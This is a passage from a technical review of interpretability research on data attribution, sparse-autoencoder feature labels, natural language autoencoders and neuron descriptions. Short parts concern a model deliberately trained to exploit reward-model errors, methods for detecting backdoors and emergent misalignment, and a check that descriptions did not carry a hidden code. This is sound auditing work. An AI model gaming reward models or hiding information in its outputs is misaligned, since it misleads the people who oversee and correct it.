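First, like Concept Influence, it uses a target other than the test loss: a function f that measures how well the head performs its function. For an induction head, the input is a repeated block of random tokens, and f measures how much the head's output favours the token that followed the current token the last time it appeared. The tokens are random so that f measures copying in general rather than knowledge of a particular phrase. Second, θ_u contains only the head's own parameters, so both gradients and the Hessian (approximated with EK-FAC) ignore the rest of the model. A positive score means that training on example z should make the head better at copying.

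Restricting the parameters reduces compute, but it leaves out indirect effects. An induction head can depend on an earlier layer's previous-token head, which attends to the token just before the current one. A training text that improved only the earlier head would get no credit for helping the induction head.

Chen, Luo and Pan trained four Pythia models, with 14 million to 160 million parameters, and scored every training sample from the period in which the head formed. For induction heads, that period contained between 0.8 and 1.2 million samples per model. They then repeated the training, either removing the gradients of the highest-scoring samples or inserting extra copies of those samples. They describe the selection as at most 10% of the data, although their figures for copies in the largest model come to about 12%. As controls, they removed or copied random samples.

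Removing the high-scoring samples delayed or weakened the head, and copying them made it form sooner. Removing or copying random samples had almost no effect. Previous-token heads showed the same pattern. This is a much stronger test than steering or reading examples, because the researchers both removed and added training data and saw how each change affected the component's formation.

The researchers go too far, though, in calling the selected samples necessary. The heads eventually reached similar strengths with or without the intervention. An induction head kept developing even when the researchers ignored a random 95% of the samples. The influential samples mostly affected how fast the head formed, and no small set of texts was necessary.

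Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, reached a similar result with a different method on a 3-million-parameter model. They estimated how the model's components would respond if particular tokens counted more in training. The induction circuit, the set of heads that does the copying, formed sooner when tokens that complete repeated patterns were given more weight, and formed later or not at all when those tokens were given less.

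Chen, Luo and Pan show only a few examples for SAE features, from two features for the 70-million-parameter model. The top samples for the first are fragments of mathematics in LaTeX. Those for the second are texts with many line breaks, such as a list of division exercises and entries from an index. The examples look sensible, but they can't show whether the method found texts that formed the features or only texts that activate them, because a LaTeX feature would be active on LaTeX in either case. Chen, Luo and Pan ran no retraining tests for these features.

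Another problem is that the paper suggests basing an SAE feature's scores on that feature's encoder and decoder weights, which belong to the SAE and not to the language model. The scores would therefore estimate which texts shape the SAE's version of the feature, not which texts taught the language model to represent LaTeX.

### When repetition is the cause

The samples that did most to form the induction heads have no subject in common. One is an XML file of colour settings in which long strings of code recur almost unchanged. Others are LaTeX documents, computer programs and database rows, and one is just the letters "Aczg" repeated. Chen, Luo and Pan report that highly repetitive samples, mostly LaTeX and XML, sped up the heads' formation the most. This makes sense because copying from earlier in a text lowers the loss most when the text is repetitive.

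Reading the top samples can't establish that repetition was the cause, but two further experiments help test this. In the first, the researchers built a control set that contained the same repeated two- and three-token phrases as the influential samples and matched them in properties such as domain. Adding the influential samples still strengthened the head more than adding the control set did. Short repeated phrases therefore don't fully explain the effect, and longer or more regular repetition may matter.

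The second experiment kept the form of the samples but not their content. A language model, instructed to ignore subject matter, extracted about 900 structural templates from the 2,000 most influential samples for the smallest Pythia model. It then wrote programs that generated new texts from those templates, and the researchers added these texts to the training data of all four models. The scores below are the average share of attention that the induction head gives to the token it should copy.

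| Model | Ordinary training data | With generated texts added |
|---|---|---|
| 14 million parameters | 0.432 | 0.485 |
| 31 million | 0.472 | 0.523 |
| 70 million | 0.304 | 0.352 |
| 160 million | 0.508 | 0.558 |

The head was stronger in every case. Templates from the smallest model worked better on the largest model than templates from the largest model's own influential samples, which raised its score only to 0.521. A control that added generated texts without the repetition would make the comparison more convincing. Even so, the result is good evidence that repetition helped build the head, whatever the texts were about.

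If the feature labels for these samples were "LaTeX notation" and "XML tags", they would explain the samples' influence much better than any shared topic would, even though they might look superficial. They would still be slightly off, because LaTeX and XML seem to help by being repetitive. One could check this by retraining with LaTeX that rarely repeats itself, and separately with repetitive text that contains no markup. If only the repetitive text strengthened the head, the cause would be repetition, and "LaTeX notation" would just describe a kind of text where repetition is common.

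## Whether feature labels describe meaning or wording

Anyone can check a label like "LaTeX notation" by looking at the text. Labels like "step-by-step reasoning" or "overconfident advice" are harder to check, and they can be wrong or misleading in several ways. Suppose the most influential examples of bad medical advice share a feature labelled "overconfident medical advice":

- The feature may respond to a token or template, such as the word "dose" or the opening "You should".
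- The label may describe more than the feature detects, which could be any mention of medicine.
- The feature may miss cases. It could be inactive on advice about insulin because a more specific feature for diabetes is active there instead.
- The label may be accurate, but the overconfidence may have had no effect on what the model learned.

Researchers can look for the first three problems by changing texts and measuring the feature's response. Ruling out the last one requires retraining.

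### Activating "reasoning" features with a few words

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested features that seem to represent reasoning. They mainly used two Gemma 3 models and a Llama model trained on the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1:

1. They recorded each feature's highest activation on texts with written-out reasoning, such as maths solutions, and on ordinary text from the Pile. They kept the 100 features with the largest difference.
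2. For each feature, they found the tokens and short phrases that activated it most in the reasoning texts.
3. They inserted a few of these into the ordinary texts. For example, they put three tokens at the start, spread them through the text, or replaced random words with them.
4. They compared the feature's activation with and without the insertion.

The first step closely resembles how Jiang and colleagues compare datasets, down to keeping only each feature's highest value in a text.

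Across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, the inserted words made 45 to 90% of the features significantly more active. This range includes increases as small as 0.2 standard deviations and uses the best result from several ways of inserting the words, which makes a positive result more likely by chance. In the 14 combinations that used the three main models, 23 to 66% of the features had a large increase (at least 0.8 standard deviations), which is still a lot for adding three words to a text such as a film review.

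Some features did not respond to inserted words, so Ma and colleagues gave them a harder test. Gemini 3 Pro guessed what pattern each feature detected, then tried to disprove the "reasoning" label by writing two kinds of text. The first kind contained the pattern but no reasoning, and counted as a counterexample if it activated the feature at more than half its maximum on the original reasoning texts. The second kind paraphrased the reasoning texts that activated the feature most, and counted if the activation fell below 5% of that maximum. Gemini had up to ten rounds to find three counterexamples of each kind.

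None of the 248 features tested this way qualified as a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to phrases like "Let's break down", "We are given" and "The problem asks".

This is strong evidence against taking such labels literally, but the test is very strict. A feature that tracked reasoning in 19 of 20 texts could still fail, since Gemini only had to find a few exceptions. Running the same test on features for concrete subjects, such as dogs, would show how many of those fail too. Ma and colleagues also accept that a model may represent reasoning across many features, which a test of single features would miss.

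They offer a mathematical reason why SAEs might favour stock phrases. Suppose the activation on a reasoning text has two parts. One is a cue such as "wait", with a strength of 1 in a single direction. The other reflects everything that varies between reasoning texts, and has a strength of 0.1 in each of 100 directions. Both parts have the same total energy, because 100 × 0.1² = 1. An SAE with a penalty on activity might subtract 0.2 from every strength and set any negative result to zero. The cue would then have a strength of 0.8, and the other 100 strengths would be zero.

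This happens even if the SAE's dictionary could represent the activation perfectly. But in the theoretical model, reasoning texts share only the cue. If the language model had a single direction for reasoning itself, an SAE could learn that direction as easily as it learns "wait".

The features that Shu and colleagues found in helpful maths attempts have similar labels, such as step-by-step arithmetic. Their SAE used embeddings of whole responses, so a few inserted words might affect its features less. This would be easy to check by paraphrasing the responses.

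### Good labels for a model that has learned nothing

Researchers often score a label by testing whether a language model can use it to predict where the feature is active. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, found that these scores do not separate trained transformers from ones with random weights, which have learned nothing.

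A plausible explanation is that a random transformer's activations still depend on which tokens are in the text. An SAE can therefore find features for particular words, and a language model can label them accurately. This matters little if researchers only use a reader model to sort training texts into groups, but much more if they claim that the model learned the labelled concept.

Randomising the SAE instead of the language model raises a similar concern. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that SAEs with frozen random encoders and decoders did about as well as fully trained ones at editing a model's behaviour and at predicting properties of texts, according to a summary by Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*. Hoang and colleagues also cite evidence that tiny adversarial changes to an input can manipulate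 the concepts an SAE represents.

### Labels that are too broad and features with gaps

A feature can also detect something between a word and a concept. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, trained SAEs on two text-embedding models. One feature in a 4,096-feature SAE responds to mathematical transforms, electrical transformers, Kafka's *The Metamorphosis* and the Transformers films. It is also active on "are autobots stronger than decepticons?", which doesn't contain the word "transform". If a labeller saw mostly maths examples, it might write "mathematical transformations", and training texts about the Transformers films would then get that label.

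*Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, the refusal study, openly reports this kind of problem in labels such as "Weak surface-form template detector" and "No coherent semantic theme". These labels are better than invented topics, but both features have large coefficients, so important parts of the formula remain unexplained. If a training pair mainly changes the coefficient of a feature with no coherent theme, nobody can tell from the label what the pair taught the model.

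When a general feature fails to activate on an input it should cover, the cause is often absorption, where a more specific feature activates instead. Peng and colleagues measured this for the prefix "a". The table shows how often each feature was active on inputs with a given two-letter prefix.

| Prefix | General "a" feature, SAE of 512 | General "a" feature, SAE of 2,048 | Specific feature, SAE of 2,048 |
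|---|---|---|---|
| ab | 96% | 24% | 87% |
| ap | 88% | 34% | 89% |
| as | 99% | 39% | 78% |
| ah | 100% | 100% | – |

In the larger SAE, the general feature still looks like a feature for "a", but it misses most inputs that begin with "ab", "ap" or "as". Specific features cover most of these instead.

Absorption can distort a summary of influential examples. Suppose 100 examples of bad medical advice each have an influence score of 1, and 60 of them are about insulin. If a feature for insulin has absorbed those 60, the feature for medicine is not active on them, so the insulin feature's total is 60 and the medicine feature's is only 40. A researcher might conclude that insulin was especially important. Removing every example in which the medicine feature is active would leave the 60 insulin examples in the training data.

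### What activates a feature and what the feature does

Even a perfect description of when a feature is active does not show how the feature affects the model. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) compared two ways of predicting that effect, using four models and simple tasks, including naming capitals and doing arithmetic.

The first prediction came from a regression measuring how the probability of the right answer varied with the feature's strength across ordinary prompts. The second came from the gradient of the model's output with respect to its activations. The researchers then switched each feature off and checked whether the probability of the right answer moved in the predicted direction. The table covers cases where switching the feature off had some effect.

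| Model | Regression predicted the right direction | Gradient predicted the right direction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 21% | 92% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 22% | 91% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 17% | 93% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35% | 97% |

The regression appears to do worse than chance partly because of how it was scored. It used only the feature's strength at the final token, so it predicted no change for features active only earlier in the prompt, and Guo and colleagues counted a prediction of no change as wrong. In GPT-2 and the Gemma models, about a third of the selected features had a clear effect according to the gradient but little or none according to the regression.

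The table compares two predictions about the same features, so it doesn't show which method chooses better features. In a separate test of that question, features chosen by gradient had a larger average effect on new prompts than features chosen by correlation, for every model and task. However, the gradient is only a local estimate, and it became unreliable when the researchers strengthened features far beyond their normal range.

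Correlation can fail to show which feature affects a model's output. Suppose two features always have the same strength, and the output depends only on the second. A regression on the first feature would find a perfect relationship with the output, even though switching that feature off would change nothing. More prompts of the same kind would not help, because the two features would have equal strength on those too. The same problem arose with the conspiracy and quotation-mark features, which were active on the same training texts.

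Most feature labels can miss how a feature affects the model's output, because labellers usually write them from texts that activate the feature. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, give an example from a single neuron, one of a model's own internal units. The neuron makes the word "John" more likely in answers about the password cracker John the Ripper and about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of what activates the neuron does not mention John.

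Describing features by their effects would not always be simple either. Hoang and colleagues removed the same SAE features from Gemma 2 2B in many contexts and found that a feature rarely changed the output in a consistent direction. For example, a feature that helps the model copy a word from earlier in the prompt will make different words more likely in different prompts, so its effects look scattered even though its function stays the same.

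Gradients are also useful only if they are taken of the output being explained. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026) scored SAE features in GPT-2 for their role in judging film reviews. The rankings from different attribution methods correlated with each other at 0.42 to 0.80, but agreed poorly with the measured effects of changing the features. The result probably differs from Guo and colleagues' because Xie and Al-Moubayed computed scores for a separate classifier trained on the features, while Guo and colleagues used the gradient of the model's own output.

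Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences so that they knew what had changed. The scores identified the affected features fairly well when the edit added a positive or negative clause (an AUROC of 0.792, where 0.5 is chance), but did little better than chance when it deleted the word that carried the sentiment (0.520). Summaries of training data that list active features may likewise fail to show what is missing. Code, for example, is often insecure because it lacks something, such as a check on user input.

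All these experiments change a trained model's activations or inputs, not how it was trained, so Guo and colleagues' percentages are not error rates for labels on training data.

Ma and colleagues' paraphrases suggest a way to test labels by retraining. Researchers could write two versions of the influential training examples, one that keeps the meaning but no longer activates the feature, and one that keeps the wording that activates the feature but changes the meaning. If only the model trained on the first version still showed the behaviour, the wording that activated the feature would not be the cause. If only the model trained on the second version did, the wording mattered, even if the label described a meaning.

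### Better labels and larger dictionaries

Some of these problems are fixable. Labellers could compare the activating phrases with texts that almost fit the label, which would be more informative than the random phrases Jiang and colleagues used. A labeller shown that "We are given a choice of three desserts" also activates a feature would be less likely to label that feature "mathematical reasoning". Checking labels on new examples, as Movva and colleagues did, also removes some inaccurate labels.

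Features can be useful even when their labels are imperfect. For example, Jiang and colleagues' search found a response that kept repeating itself. But repetition is a property of a text's form, so this is only weak evidence that features can detect something like bad intent.

Peng and colleagues argue that larger SAEs would help too. In their theory, a model builds its activations from a fixed set of basic features. Small SAEs find the most common ones and larger SAEs find progressively rarer ones, provided that enough features can be active at once. They tested this with SAEs of 512 to 131,072 features:

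- About 70% of the features in an SAE of 4,096 had a close match in every larger SAE. The share was 60 to 66% when the researchers compared activations instead of directions.
- SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26 to 59% of their features. Principal component analysis, a standard method without sparse codes, shared at most 15%.
- The general "a" feature got worse as the SAE grew, then recovered at the largest sizes. In the 131,072-feature SAE, features for the different meanings of "transform" were also mostly separate.

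The recovery of the "a" feature may have little to do with dictionary size. The smallest SAEs allowed 32 active features per text and the largest allowed 128. When Peng and colleagues gave the small SAEs the same limit as the large ones, the dip disappeared. Absorption may therefore happen mainly because the limit is too low for the SAE to use both the general and the specific feature.

These results look more encouraging than Paulo and Belrose's finding that most features of a large SAE depend on its random starting weights, but the two studies measured different things. Peng and colleagues followed the features of a small SAE, which tend to be common, and found that common features were more likely to persist. Paulo and Belrose compared all the features of two large SAEs, including the rare ones. Peng and colleagues also used embedding models, which produce one vector for a whole text,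 so their results may not carry over to the token activations that most attribution studies use. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) links stability to how closely a feature's neighbours crowd around it.

If common features are the most stable, the features most useful for explaining influential examples may be less stable. For example, a feature for English text may appear in every SAE but explain very little, while a more informative feature, such as one for advice to skip medication, may depend on the SAE's random starting weights. Repeating the summary with a second SAE would show which findings recur.

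Stability also doesn't show that a feature represents meaning. Every SAE might learn a feature for "Let's break down", since the phrase is common and easy to detect.

### Describing activations without an SAE

Two newer methods replace the SAE's fixed list of features. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) trains two copies of a language model together. The first receives an activation and writes a description of it, and the second reconstructs the activation from that description alone. Reinforcement learning rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction. After training, the reconstructions accounted for 60 to 80% of the variance in the activations.

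This training could in principle produce a secret code instead of meaningful descriptions. To check, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, translated them into French and shuffled the order of their points. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the information must be in the descriptions' meaning.

The descriptions are often wrong about details. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a specific source that the text did not mention. Claims about general themes and claims that appeared at several tokens were more reliable. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training.

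In one case, the method led researchers to training data. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one conversation, the descriptions mentioned Russian before the word "vodka" appeared in the user's message, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a response left in its original language, and they found such examples when they looked.

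The descriptions suggested what to look for, but the researchers found the examples by inspecting the data. They did not use the method to label training examples or explain influence scores. Removing the faulty examples and retraining would be a stronger test of whether they caused the problem.

The number of tokens required is a serious obstacle to labelling whole datasets this way. Each description takes about 500 tokens, so describing one activation from each of 10,000 training examples would take about 5 million. Describing the activation at every token would take about 1.5 billion if the examples averaged 300 tokens.

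Descriptions from a natural language autoencoder can capture a broader idea that SAE features miss. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked an AI agent to investigate a model deliberately trained to exploit known errors in reward models. One of the model's habits was adding chocolate to recipes. SAE features identified the chocolate but not the reason for it. The natural-language descriptions sometimes named the errors in reward models, which helped the agent find the cause without access to the model's training data. The SAE was at a disadvantage because it was trained on generic text that did not mention these errors. The natural language autoencoder was trained on the same kind of text, but it started as a copy of the model under investigation, which had already learned about the errors.

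The other method describes a model's neurons directly. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata) argues that networks are not, as researchers had thought, arbitrary tangles of concepts that a tool like an SAE must first separate. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. AI agents ran experiments on individual neurons and wrote short descriptions of them. Given a description, a judge model distinguished texts that activated the neuron from random texts with 95% accuracy. When a neuron was switched off, simulating its strong activations from the description repaired 73% of the repairable damage.

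The 95% figure does not show whether the descriptions capture meaning, because a description of wording, such as "the phrase 'We are given'", could also separate activating texts from random ones very well. The repair test is more relevant because it measures whether the description predicts activity that the model depends on. Tigges and colleagues also study how other neurons use a neuron's output, which should help with cases like "John".

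These tests evaluate descriptions of neurons, not explanations of training data. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examine the effects of training more directly by comparing the neurons of a fine-tuned model with those of the original to find hidden behaviours, such as backdoors and emergent misalignment. This method looks for changes in the model's weights, so it doesn't identify the training texts that caused them. In their tests, neurons also detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches did, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Researchers could use the same neurons to label training texts, but would then have to retrain the model to check whether those texts had any effect.
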